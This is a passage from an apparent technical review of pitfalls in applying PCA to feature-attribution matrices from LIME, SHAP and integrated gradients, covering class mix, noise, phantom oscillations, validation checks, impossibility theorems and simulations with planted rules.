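| Report | Does the word occur? | Effect of deleting it | LIME coefficient without the limit | Entry in the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Not applicable | None | 0 |
| 2 | Yes | None | 0 | 0 |
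| 3 | Yes | Output falls by 0.04 | 0.04, the eleventh largest | 0 |

PCA receives only the last column, so it treats absent words, ignored words and words that LIME cut from the list the same way.

LIME's limit on the number of words per report can even create a component. Suppose every report contains the same two words, each contributing 1 point, and LIME keeps only one of them. Random sampling then decides which word stays. About half of the rows are close to (1, 0) and the rest close to (0, 1), so PCA finds a component, (0.71, −0.71), that explains nearly all the variance. The plot appears to show two groups of reports for which the model relies on different words. Without the limit, every row would be about (1, 1), and only noise would remain after centring.

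Raising the limit above the number of words in the longest report avoids this problem. A second table recording which words occur in each report lets the analyst distinguish absent words from ignored ones.

### The mix of examples

The keyword example in the previous section had three equally common classes, and its two components each explained half the variance. In the next table, only how common the classes are changes, and every report still contains one keyword with an attribution of 3.

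| Shares of the classes | Component 1 | Variance | Component 2 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 10%, 10% | (0.82, −0.41, −0.41) | 71% | (0, 0.71, −0.71) | 29% |
| 45%, 45%, 10% | (0.71, −0.71, 0) | 77% | (0.41, 0.41, −0.82) | 23% |

When the three keywords' reports make up 45, 45 and 10 per cent of the total, the third keyword has a loading of zero on the first component, although it is as decisive in its own reports as the other two are in theirs. Dhaubhadel and colleagues also influenced their components through the mix of reports when they capped each combination of true and predicted class at 1,000.

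Population geneticists have studied in detail how sample sizes affect a PCA plot, because they use PCA to look for ancestry in tables with a row for each person and a column for each genetic variant. McVean shows that, of two populations, the one with the larger sample lies closer to the centre of the plot. When populations on a regular grid exchange migrants with their neighbours, the plot reproduces the grid if the samples are equal but distorts it if they are not. *Theoretical Formulation of Principal Components Analysis* gives an example in which unequal samples place three equally related populations at uneven distances.

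Elhaik (2022), in *Principal Component Analyses (PCA)-based findings in population genetic studies are highly biased*, uses colours to demonstrate the problem. Red is (1, 0, 0), Green (0, 1, 0), Blue (0, 0, 1) and Black (0, 0, 0). Apart from scale, this is the keyword example with a fourth class whose reports have no attributions. With equal numbers of each colour, the first two components explain eight-ninths of the variance, and Black lies in the middle of the other three. Changing the group sizes can make Black seem closest to Blue, to Red or to Green in Elhaik's plots.

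One of these plots uses 10 red, 10 green, 5 blue and 200 black samples. Red, Green and Blue each have a true distance of 1 from Black. In the plane of the first two components, the calculated distances are 1.00 for Red and Green but 0.07 for Blue. The blue group is small and adds little variance, so its direction falls almost entirely on the third component, which the plot leaves out. In an attribution plot, examples of a rare class could likewise appear on top of examples with no attributions.

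The colour example alone is too narrow to support Elhaik's conclusion that between 32,000 and 216,000 genetic studies need re-evaluation. A reply on GitHub, dshriner's *Response to Elhaik (PMID 36038559)*, reworks the example and distinguishes computing the components, which makes the columns uncorrelated, from discarding some of the components. With all three components, PCA only rotates the data, so every distance stays correct. The error comes from reading distances in a plot that omits a component. McVean's analysis also makes the effect of sample sizes predictable, so an analyst who knows the sizes can allow for it.

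The journal *eLife* has retracted a later paper by Mohseni and Elhaik that criticised the use of PCA on fossil measurements. According to the retraction notice by Behrens, Elhaik could not verify the findings, and Mohseni disagreed with the retraction. The colour example does not depend on that paper and is easy to recompute.

McVean considers subsampling to equal group sizes the only way to avoid the distortion. *The peruvian genome project* instead weighted people by the inverse of their group's size. Weighting can merely change which groups stand out, as in *Identifying cryptic population structure in multigenerational pedigrees in a Mexican American sample*. The researchers highlighted three of the largest families in their first plot. After they gave all families equal weight, one of these remained distinct, but the three smallest families looked like outliers. No mix is neutral, but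 the natural mix suits questions about the model's predictions in everyday use, and a balanced mix suits comparisons between classes.

### Right angles, near ties and waves

Principal components are always at right angles, even if the patterns behind the attributions are not. Suppose a model's attributions combine two patterns. One gives attribution only to the first feature, in the direction (1, 0), and the other gives it equally to both features, in the direction (0.71, 0.71). If the strengths of the patterns vary independently, each with a variance of 1, the first component is (0.92, 0.38), halfway between the two directions. The second is (0.38, −0.92), which gives the features opposite signs although neither pattern does.

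Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, show an oval cloud, a mixture of several clouds and the outline of a dinosaur that all have identical principal components. They mention methods that don't require components to be at right angles, such as independent component analysis, but warn that more flexible methods can produce false patterns too.

Components are also unstable when their eigenvalues are close. If two uncorrelated features have variances of 1.01 and 1.00, each component is a single feature. A covariance of 0.01 between them turns the first component from (1, 0) to (0.85, 0.53). For roughly normal data, the sampling error of an eigenvalue λ is about λ√(2/n), or 4.5 per cent with 1,000 examples. Two components whose eigenvalues differ by less than this may swap places or mix in a new sample, although the plane they span may be stable.

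PCA tends to produce wave-shaped components when the data vary smoothly over time or space. For example, a model might predict a harvest by adding up the rainfall of four seasons. All the weights are 1, so the gradient × input attributions are the rainfall figures. In this example, each season's rainfall has a variance of 1, and the correlation is 0.5 between neighbouring seasons and 0.2 between opposite seasons.

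| Component | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 55% |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | 0 | 20% |
| 3 | 0 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | 20% |
| 4 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 5% |

Components 2 and 3 are waves with one cycle per year. The model treats all four seasons alike, so these waves don't mean that it contrasts spring with autumn. They arise because the correlation between two seasons depends only on how far apart the seasons are. *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (2024) derives the same result for physical systems in which every site has the same statistics. With enough data, the components of such systems approximate the sines and cosines of a Fourier analysis.

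Shinn (2023) named these patterns in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis*. Small shifts between examples can cause them too. In a blog post, Konstantin (2012) made 1,000 randomly shifted copies of one random signal, and PCA on the copies produced sine and cosine waves.

If examples change gradually along a line, the first component often resembles half a cosine wave and the second a full one. A plot of one against the other forms an arch, because cos 2t = 2cos²t − 1. If the examples are patients who differ only in age, the two ends and the bend of the arch may look like three separate groups.

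Geneticists once drew historical conclusions from such shapes. *Simulation of Molecular Data under Diverse Evolutionary Scenarios* recounts that Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues interpreted gradients in component maps of Europe as traces of ancient expansions. Novembre and Stephens then showed that similar gradients arise without any expansion if people are more closely related to those who live nearby. In later simulations of expansions, the gradient often ran at right angles to the direction of expansion. Frichot, Schoville and colleagues (2012) developed a version of PCA that models the similarity between neighbouring places separately, in *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation*.

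A wave in the components can also reflect something the model learned. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) studies a network that predicts properties of atomic nuclei. The first two components of the network's internal representation of proton numbers include a split between even and odd numbers. In phantom oscillations, lower frequencies explain more variance, so an alternating pattern should appear in a late component, as it does in the rainfall table. Its appearance in the first two components is evidence that the network learned something about even and odd numbers.

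### Noise in the matrix

Suppose every entry of the attribution matrix is independent noise with a variance of 1. The true covariance matrix then has no preferred direction, and all its eigenvalues are 1. In a sample, some directions have a larger variance by chance, and PCA puts the largest first. For n examples and p features, the largest eigenvalue is about

(1 + √(p/n))²

With 1,000 examples and 500 features, noise alone can produce a first component with 2.9 times the average variance, so a component of that size is no evidence of a pattern. With 13,000 examples, the value falls to 1.4. Even 2.9 times the average is only 0.6 per cent of the total variance across 500 features. Noise of this kind could not produce the first component in the lung cancer study, which accounts for 39 per cent, but it could produce many of the smaller ones.

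Noise also hides real patterns. If a true direction adds variance ℓ to the noise, the first component points towards it only if ℓ exceeds √(p/n), which is 0.71 here. With ℓ = 1, the largest eigenvalue is about 3.0, barely above what noise alone produces, and the component is about 55 degrees from the true direction. With ℓ = 5, the angle is about 19 degrees. McVean saw such a threshold when simulating 80 genomes from one population and 20 from another. PCA could not separate the populations with 10 or 100 genetic variants, but it could with 1,000.

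LIME's random sampling adds noise too. If the resulting errors are independent and have the same variance τ² in every column, they add τ² to every eigenvalue of the true covariance matrix without changing its eigenvectors. Unequal error variances can distort the picture more. For example, if one word's scores have an error variance of 9 and the other words' scores have an error variance of 1, a large component can consist almost entirely of the noisy word.

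*GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) measured LIME's instability on ImageNet photographs. The study ran LIME with ten random seeds and compared the 20 highest-scoring patches using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of patches in both lists by the number in either. With the default bandwidth of 0.25 and more than 2,000 perturbed copies, the index was about 0.4, so two runs shared only 11 or 12 of their top 20 patches.

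They trace the problem to LIME's weights. In an image with 20 patches, a typical copy has ten patches switched off and gets a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. Even a copy with a single patch off gets about 10⁻⁷, and hardly any copies are that close to the original. The fitted model therefore has almost no data, and a penalty on large coefficients pulls the scores towards zero.

Their remedy is to draw mostly nearby copies and weight them equally. With enough copies, the scores converge to LIME's, and the rankings were stable with 200 to 400 copies. At a bandwidth of 0.25, however, the formula switches each patch off only about once in nine million draws, so all 400 copies would normally be identical to the original image. Some of the stability at that setting may therefore arise because the image was not perturbed.

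### Checks and what they rule out

*Parallel analysis*, which the psychologist John Horn introduced in 1965, tests whether a component is larger than chance would produce. In a common version, the analyst shuffles each column of the matrix separately, which keeps the column's values but breaks its relationship with the other columns. The analyst repeats this many times and keeps only components whose eigenvalues exceed those from, say, 95 per cent of the shuffled matrices. *Theory and evidence of amplitude control by frequency detuning*, a study of simulated neurons, used 10,000 permutations to test explained variance in this way.

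A component that passes the test is unlikely to come from unrelated columns, but it may still come from correlations in the data, as in the rainfall example. A component that reflects an important feature can also fail. If a feature's attributions have a large variance and are uncorrelated with the others, that feature forms a component by itself. Shuffling leaves its variance unchanged, so the shuffled tables have an equally large eigenvalue.

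*Bootstrap resampling* tests whether a component depends on a few particular examples. The analyst draws as many examples as the original table has, with replacement, then reruns PCA and compares the loadings over many repetitions. Because a component's sign is arbitrary, the analyst has to align the signs first, or opposite loadings would cancel when averaged. If two eigenvalues are close, it makes more sense to compare the planes that their components span than the individual components. Resampling should also keep related examples together. In the kidney study, where one patient could have several visits, the analyst would draw patients rather than visits.

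The eigenvalues of a PCA can be stable across samples while the component directions still change, so the loadings need a separate check. *A Geometric Morphometrics Approach for Predicting Olfactory Region Accessibility* ran PCA on random subsets of nasal cavities, 100 times at each subset size, and the variance explained by the first five components stabilised at about 50 cavities. That result does not show whether the loadings had also stabilised.

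Balanced subsampling can show how much the PCA picture depends on the class mix of the original table, whereas an ordinary bootstrap cannot because it reproduces that mix. *Interpreting imported malaria genomes* drew 20 subsets with equal numbers of parasites from each reference country and found broadly the same PCA pattern each time.

*Repeated LIME runs* isolate the sampling noise. Knab and colleagues point out that someone who sees unstable explanations cannot tell whether the model or LIME is the cause. Running LIME twice on the same model and inputs answers this, because only the perturbations differ. If R₁ and R₂ are the two tables of scores and their errors are independent, then

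noise covariance = ½ · covariance of (R₁ − R₂)

Suppose the variance along a direction is 5 in one run, and half the variance of the differences between two runs along that direction is 3. Then only 2 of the 5 units are repeatable. Averaging m runs divides the noise variance by m. Comparing runs cannot detect errors that every run shares, such as those from a poor choice of bandwidth.

PCA of the raw inputs, such as word counts, shows patterns in the data without involving the model. If the first component of the attributions has no counterpart there, the data alone cannot explain it, but the attribution method might. If the components match, the model may rely on the main patterns in the data, or the attributions may only reproduce those patterns.

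Randomising the model's weights is the most direct way to distinguish these possibilities. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the attributions. Plain gradients changed markedly. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative signals on the way back through the network, produced nearly the same pictures. With gradient × input, the outline of the object can stay visible because the gradient is multiplied by the input.

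To test whether components reflect what the model learned, the analyst runs PCA on attributions from several randomised models and compares the results with those from the trained model. In the previous section's linear model, with weights (2, 1) and feature variances of 0.01 and 4, the second feature formed the first component. If the analyst replaces the weights with independent draws from a normal distribution, the second feature still comes first in about 97 per cent of cases. The component correctly identifies the feature that accounts for most of the variation in predictions, but it provides almost no evidence about what the model learned.

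Later work questions how much the randomisation test shows about an attribution method. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the task can determine the result. If the relevant object is always in the same place, even good attributions may change little when the weights are randomised. Binder and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that randomising the upper layers preserves large activations in the lower layers, so the attributions should stay somewhat similar. They also found that uninformative, noise-like attributions do well on the test because they look different each time. A component that changes when the weights are randomised may therefore be noise, so it still needs to be checked with a bootstrap or repeated runs, in which a noise component would also change.

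## Theorems on features that attributions miss or wrongly credit

The checks in the previous section test for components that do not come from the model. A local method can also make the opposite error and give no attribution to a feature that the model uses. PCA cannot restore such a feature, and neither can mean absolute attributions, clusters or any other summary computed only from the attribution matrix. As before, worked examples without a named source are original.

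### Saturation

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a simple example of a missed feature, a network with one input and one rectified linear unit:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The output equals x up to x = 1 and then saturates, meaning it stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so gradient × input gives x an attribution of zero. Yet x is the only input, and setting it to zero would lower the output from 1 to 0. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) describes this as a well-known problem of gradient × input.

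Saturation can also change the sign of a loading. With a second feature z, the output becomes 1 − max(0, 1 − x) + z. Suppose the data contain only two kinds of example, in equal numbers.

| Example | Output | Gradient × input for x and z | Integrated gradients for x and z |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0.5, z = 0.5 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| x = 2, z = 1 | 2 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

With gradient × input, the only component is (0.71, −0.71), as though x and z had opposite effects on the output. The attributions add up to 1 in both rows, although the output doubles. With integrated gradients and a baseline of zero, the only component is (0.71, 0.71).

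Integrated gradients avoid the problem here. From x = 0 to x = 2, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second half, so the average slope is 0.5 and the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1.

Integrated gradients can still miss a feature. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3 with a baseline of zero. Along the straight path from the baseline, x₁ is always the smaller, so it gets the whole attribution of 1 and x₂ gets zero, even though setting x₂ to zero would also lower the output to zero. Shapley values computed from the same baseline give each feature 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between the two answers somewhat subjective.

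Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) give the general rule in *Null importance* that a feature's integrated gradient is zero if the output does not depend on that feature anywhere along the path. The integrated gradient can also be zero when the output does depend on the feature, because positive and negative slopes along the path can cancel. Likewise, a feature that adds nothing to any set of other features has a Shapley value of zero, but a zero can also come from contributions that cancel.

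### A single zero and a whole column of zeros

*SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) shows such a cancellation in a model with two binary features. All four combinations of feature values are equally common, so the features are independent and correlation cannot be the cause. The table uses one version of this model and adds the SHAP values for all four inputs.

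| x₁ | x₂ | Output | SHAP value of x₁ | SHAP value of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −5 | −2 | −3 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

At (1, 1), fixing x₁ = 1 guarantees an output of 1 whatever x₂ is. Létoffé and colleagues therefore call x₁ relevant and x₂ irrelevant to this prediction, yet x₂ gets all the credit. Revealing x₁ first raises the expected output from 0 to 1, while revealing it second lowers the expected output from 2 to 1, so the two changes cancel. They construct similar examples among smooth regression models, so the problem does not depend on jumps in the output.

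Pooling many predictions helps PCA detect x₁ in this case. The column for x₁ contains −2, 2 and two zeros, and the first component is (0.29, 0.96), which accounts for 76 per cent of the variance. PCA would miss x₁ completely only if its attribution were the same in every row.

*How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) proves that a feature can have a SHAP value of zero at every data point even when the model's output changes with it. In the paper's example, the data lie on a ring in the plane of two features, and the output visibly changes with feature 1 around the ring, but the SHAP value of feature 1 is zero at every point of the ring. This is possible because the usual version of SHAP fills in unknown features independently of the known ones, so it runs the model on combinations that lie off the ring. The researchers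 used linear programming to choose outputs there that cancel the effect of feature 1 on the ring.

A ring of four points is enough to show how this works. Suppose the data contain only (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), in equal numbers, and the model is

f = x₁(1 − 4x₂²)

On these four points the output equals x₁ exactly. The SHAP values at (1, 0) are measured from the average output, which is 0. If only x₁ = 1 is known, x₂ is 0 half of the time and ±1 the other half. The model outputs 1 at (1, 0) and −3 at (1, 1) and (1, −1), two points that never occur in the data, so the expected output is ½ · 1 + ½ · (−3) = −1. If only x₂ = 0 is known, the expected output is 0. With both known, it is 1. Feature x₁ thus contributes −1 if it comes first and +1 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is 0. Feature x₂ contributes 0 if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is 1.

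| Inputs | Output | SHAP value of x₁ | SHAP value of x₂ | Share of the data | Share after permuting columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 25% | 12.5% |
| (−1, 0) | −1 | 0 | −1 | 25% | 12.5% |
| (0, 1) and (0, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| (1, 1) and (1, −1) | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0% | 12.5% |
| (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 12.5% |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 25% |

PCA on the original data gives a single component, (0, 1), which accounts for all the variance. It consists entirely of x₂, although x₁ alone determines every output in the data.

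### The extended support and its consequences for PCA

Bhattacharjee and colleagues solve the problem by checking SHAP values at more inputs. Their *extended support* contains every combination of the values that each feature takes in the data. In the four-point example, it is the full grid of nine points. They prove that a feature's SHAP value is zero everywhere on the extended support if and only if the output does not depend on that feature there.

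In practice, an analyst can sample the extended support as follows.

1. Permute each column of the data table separately, so that the features become independent.
2. Compute the SHAP values for the permuted rows, with the permuted table as the reference data.
3. Average the absolute SHAP values of each feature.

In the example, a quarter of the permuted rows are corners of the grid, where x₁ has a SHAP value of 2 or −2, so its mean absolute attribution rises from 0 to 0.5, matching that of x₂. The result now describes the model on a population that includes impossible combinations, which account for all of x₁'s attribution. This result is useful for deciding whether the model's formula needs x₁, but less useful for explaining the model's predictions on real data.

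A further theorem allows for small attributions instead of exact zeros. If the output lies between 0 and 1, the model has d features and the mean absolute SHAP value of a feature on the permuted population is at most ε, then some function without that feature approximates the model with a mean squared error below

d²ε

The bound is loose for models with many features. A constant prediction of 0.5 has a mean squared error of at most 0.25, so with 333 features, as in the kidney study, the theorem improves on that guarantee only if ε is below about two millionths. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove a similar bound for KernelSHAP, the most popular way to approximate SHAP values. They do not recommend either method as a first choice for discarding features, and present the permutation as a correction for analysts who already use SHAP values for this purpose.

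These theorems concern mean absolute values, but part of the result carries over to PCA. If feature i's column in the attribution table contains only zeros, so do row i and column i of the covariance matrix S. For an eigenvector v with eigenvalue λ, the i-th entry of Sv = λv is then 0 = λvᵢ. The feature therefore has zero loading on every component with nonzero variance, whether or not the table is centred.

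Small attributions also limit the loadings. The variance of column i equals the sum of λₖvᵢₖ² over all components. If the output lies between 0 and 1, every SHAP value lies between −1 and 1, so the column's variance is at most ε and

|vᵢₖ| ≤ √(ε/λₖ)

With ε = 0.0004 and a first eigenvalue of 0.04, for example, the feature's loading on the first component is at most 0.1.

A feature with small loadings on the first two components is not necessarily safe to discard. It may have a large loading on the third, as "adenocarcinoma" did in the lung cancer study, or it may have the same large attribution in every row, which centring removes. An analyst deciding which features to discard should therefore use the mean absolute values from the permuted table rather than the loadings.

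The ring example is a mathematical construction, but people can also deliberately build models that mislead perturbation-based explanations.

### When attributions are no better than guessing

The previous examples concern particular functions, but Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a result about attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is *complete* if its attributions sum to the output minus a reference output, such as the average prediction. It is *linear* if the attributions for a sum of models are the sums of the attributions for each model. SHAP values and integrated gradients have both properties.

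The theorem concerns questions about how the model behaves near an input. One is whether the output would rise if a feature increased slightly. People who want to change a decision need to know this, for example whether a higher income would improve their loan score. Researchers call this the problem of recourse. Another question is whether the model responds to a feature that should be irrelevant, such as a watermark.

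To answer such a question, an analyst applies some rule to the attributions, for instance "a positive attribution means that the output would rise". The rule's sensitivity is the share of cases in which it correctly answers yes, and its specificity is the share in which it correctly answers no. In the worst case over the possible models,

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Flipping a coin achieves the same. The theorem assumes a moderately rich class of models, which neural networks easily satisfy. The models must be flexible enough to change their behaviour near the input and compensate elsewhere, and some of the reference data must lie away from the input, where the models compensate.

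Three functions of one feature, x, show why. The feature is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the prediction to explain is at x = 0.

| Function | Output at 0 | Average output | SHAP value at 0 | Slope at 0 | Output at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x − x² | 0 | −1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.09 |
| −x − x² | 0 | −1/3 | 1/3 | −1 | −0.11 |
| −x² | 0 | −1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | −0.01 |

With only one feature, completeness requires the SHAP value to equal the output minus its average. All three functions have the same SHAP value, although a small increase in x raises the output of one, lowers that of another and barely changes that of −x². Adding terms in other features would not distinguish the functions, because linearity means those terms don't affect the attribution of x.

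The theorem limits what an analyst can learn from one attribution vector. A whole attribution matrix provides more information, especially alongside the feature values. Plotting the SHAP values of x against x would trace out each function, apart from a constant, and the three curves would look quite different. PCA does not use the feature values. For x − x² and −x − x², the SHAP values have the same distribution over the data, with a variance of 0.42. If the model adds terms in other, independent features, PCA also gives the same components for both versions. PCA could distinguish −x² from these two, because the SHAP values for −x² have a variance of only 0.09.

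Plain gradients are linear but not complete, so the theorem does not cover them. In the table they give the right answer for each function. A gradient predicts the effect of a very small change well as long as the slope does not change much nearby. The zero gradient in the saturation example is correct for such changes, since changing x slightly from 2 does not affect the output. It is misleading only if it is read as the effect of reducing x to zero.

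Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on inputs chosen to answer it. They show that repeated evaluations like this can outperform complex attribution methods. In the table, one extra evaluation at x = 0.1 distinguishes the functions. If the question covers many possible changes, the analyst can sample them at random. If at least 1 per cent of the changes of interest reverse a decision, 299 independent random trials will find one with a probability of at least 95 per cent, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. The number of trials needed doesn't depend on how many features the model has.

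The result is about the worst case, so it does not imply that SHAP values are usually uninformative. For a linear model with known feature means, a feature's SHAP value determines its weight whenever the feature differs from its mean. But an analyst who doesn't know the model's form cannot tell from the attributions alone whether they are informative in a given case.

### Credit for features that do not matter

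Attributions can also credit a feature that plays no part in a prediction. The simplest cause is correlation. Suppose the model is f = x₁, and x₂ is an exact copy of x₁. If SHAP fills in unknown features with values that are likely given the known ones, x₂ predicts f as well as x₁ does, so each feature gets half the credit. The first principal component is then (0.71, 0.71) instead of (1, 0). *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) raises the same objection to SAGE, a method that uses Shapley values to measure how much each feature contributes to predictive accuracy.

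Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, show that wrong credit can arise even when the features are independent and the computation is exact. In one of their test models, x₆ decides which of two formulas applies:

f = x₁ + x₂ if x₆ ≤ 0, and f = x₃ + x₄ if x₆ > 0

All features are uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. When x₆ is negative, the SHAP values of x₁ and x₂ are three-quarters of the feature values, and those of x₃ and x₄ are one-quarter of the feature values. For example, if x₁ = x₂ = 0.2 and x₃ = x₄ = 1, then x₁ and x₂, which are in the active formula, get 0.15 each, while x₃ and x₄, which are in the inactive formula, get 0.25 each.

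This happens because SHAP averages over every order in which the features can be revealed, and x₃ provides information about the output while x₆ is unknown. Crediting x₃ is therefore reasonable as an explanation of how the prediction differs from the average, but wrong as a description of the formula that applies to this example. Amoukou and Brunel prove a general version of this result for models that use different linear formulas in different rectangular regions. They also report that LIME has trouble finding the locally important features of such models.

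### Regional leave-out attribution

Amoukou and Brunel propose a method between local and global explanation, which they call R-LOCO (regional leave out covariates). It works as follows.

1. Fit a predictor with all the features, and another without feature j, for each j in turn.
2. For each example, record how much worse the prediction becomes without each feature. This gives one vector of changes per example.
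3. Cluster these vectors.
4. Use the average vector of a cluster as the explanation for all its members.

In the model with two formulas, leaving out x₁ changes the squared error by x₁² when x₆ ≤ 0 and has no effect otherwise. The average vectors for the two regions are (1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0, 1/3) and (0, 0, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 1/3), so clustering can separate the regions. If each cluster lies within a single region, its attributions depend only on that region's formula.

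The researchers tested R-LOCO on three artificial models with regions. They excluded the switching features and counted how many of the k top-ranked features were among the k features the model used for the example. The table gives this count as a percentage, averaged over 50 runs.

| Method | Linear formulas | Formulas with squares and roots | Formulas with interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO | 97 | 86 | 67 |
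| R-LOCO, given the true regions | 100 | 100 | 94 |
| One global leave-out ranking | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| SHAP | 41 | 30 | 44 |
| LIME | 53 | 43 | 44 |

The SHAP result for the linear formulas is surprisingly low. With exact SHAP values of three-quarters and one-quarter of the features, the used features should fill about 80 per cent of the top two places. The table therefore probably overstates how badly SHAP does on this model, although R-LOCO would still do better.

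Ordinary PCA would not find the two regions even if perfect local attributions replaced the SHAP values. These would be (x₁, x₂, 0, 0) in one region and (0, 0, x₃, x₄) in the other. The four columns have equal variances and no covariance, because positive and negative values cancel, so every direction explains the same amount of variance. If PCA is applied to the absolute values instead, the first component is (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5) and explains 70 per cent of the variance.

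However, ignoring the sign can hide differences between regions. Amoukou and Brunel give the example of a model that returns x₂ when x₁ is positive and −x₂ when it is negative. Leaving out either feature changes the squared error by x₂² in both regions, so the regions look identical. Adding the signed changes to the vectors separates the regions.

The researchers set the highest- or lowest-ranked features to zero in two real datasets, about diabetes and Californian housing, and measured how much predictive performance fell. On the diabetes data, R-LOCO did best, and clustering SHAP values did no better than using them individually. On the housing data, R-LOCO was best at finding the top three features, but another regional method was slightly better for the features after those. These tests suit R-LOCO because it also ranks features by their effect on predictive performance.

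Leave-out methods can also miss features that a model uses. Raskutti and colleagues consider an outcome equal to (x₁ + x₂)/2, where x₁ and x₂ are identical in the data. A predictor refitted without one of them is just as accurate, so both get an importance of zero. But the output of a model that computes (x₁ + x₂)/2 changes when only one of them changes. A zero from a leave-out method means that the feature can be dropped without making predictions less accurate, and other features may have taken its place.

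In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that when features are collinear, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. They checked the mathematics with the proof assistant Lean. The order of a collinear pair is effectively a coin flip. They propose averaging SHAP values over an ensemble of models.

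## Simulations and models with planted rules

The examples in the previous section show what can go wrong in principle. In a simulation, researchers plant a rule in the data, train an ordinary model and check whether a summary of its attributions recovers the rule. They also have to confirm that the model learned the rule, since an explanation cannot reveal a rule that the model does not use. Worked examples without a named source are original.

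### Two routes to one class

Lin and Fukuyama (2026), in *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis*, planted two separate routes to the same class. They drew 1,500 points with ten independent features, each spread evenly between −5 and 5. Class 3 has a score of zero, and the other two classes have the scores

score of class 1 = 4x₁x₂ + 4x₁ + 4x₂ + weaker terms

score of class 2 = 4x₁x₂ − 4x₁ − 4x₂ + weaker terms

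The weaker terms are the other eight features, each multiplied by a random coefficient, usually between −2 and 2. The scores determine the class probabilities, from which the researchers drew the labels. Most points with positive x₁ and x₂ fall in class 1, and most with both negative fall in class 2. Class 3 consists of two groups of points, those with positive x₁ and negative x₂ and those with the reverse.

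The signs of x₁ and x₂ do not always determine the class. At x₁ = 5 and x₂ = −0.5, class 1 has a score of 8 before the weaker terms are added, so it is far more likely than class 3. Without the weaker terms, about a quarter of the points with opposite signs belong to class 1 or 2.

Lin and Fukuyama trained a decision tree, a neural network and XGBoost, which adds up the predictions of many small trees. The decision tree was 89 per cent accurate on held-out points, XGBoost 94 per cent and the neural network 96 per cent. Each feature has one SHAP value per class, so each point has an attribution vector with 30 entries. The researchers plotted these vectors with UMAP, a nonlinear method designed to keep neighbouring points together in two dimensions, and grouped them with HDBSCAN, which identifies dense regions.

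The raw data showed no clusters, as expected for evenly spread points. The SHAP vectors of all three models formed four main clusters: one for class 1, one for class 2, and one for each of the two routes to class 3. The average feature values in each cluster had the expected signs.

Lin and Fukuyama used PCA only to plot the clusters, not to find them. For each cluster, they added up the average SHAP values one feature at a time, starting with the largest. This traces a path through a space with one dimension per class, and they used PCA to project the paths into two dimensions. The paths for the two routes to class 3 ended close together but took different directions to get there.

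This is good evidence that SHAP vectors can reveal known subgroups when the features are independent, two of them dominate and there are only three classes. The accuracy of the grouping is less clear because Lin and Fukuyama do not report how many points fell in the wrong cluster. They also ran HDBSCAN on only one model's vectors and used the resulting groups to colour the other models' plots. They identify that model as the neural network in the text but as XGBoost in a figure caption.

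The decision tree's vectors also formed many tiny clusters. A tree sorts inputs into a limited number of endpoints, called leaves, and approximates a smooth formula in steps. Each cluster corresponded to a leaf, so a small cluster may only show where the tree happened to divide the data.

The number of clusters also depends on how finely the analyst divides them. Lin and Fukuyama (2025), in *SHAP-Based Supervised Clustering for Sample Classification and the Generalized Waterfall Plot*, ran the same simulation with XGBoost alone and found the same four clusters. A finer setting split the cluster with positive x₁ and x₂ according to one of the eight weaker features, which has a small effect on the scores.

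### Would PCA have found the two routes?

A simplified version of the simulation shows what PCA on the attribution matrix would do. Suppose only the signs of x₁ and x₂ determine the class, all four sign combinations are equally common, and the model gives the correct class a probability of 1. Each cell below lists the SHAP values of x₁ and x₂, in that order.

| Signs of x₁ and x₂ | Class | Explaining class 1 | Explaining class 2 | Explaining class 3 |
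|---|---|---|---|---|
| +, + | 1 | 0.375, 0.375 | −0.125, −0.125 | −0.25, −0.25 |
| −, − | 2 | −0.125, −0.125 | 0.375, 0.375 | −0.25, −0.25 |
| +, − | 3 | 0.125, −0.375 | −0.375, 0.125 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| −, + | 3 | −0.375, 0.125 | 0.125, −0.375 | 0.25, 0.25 |

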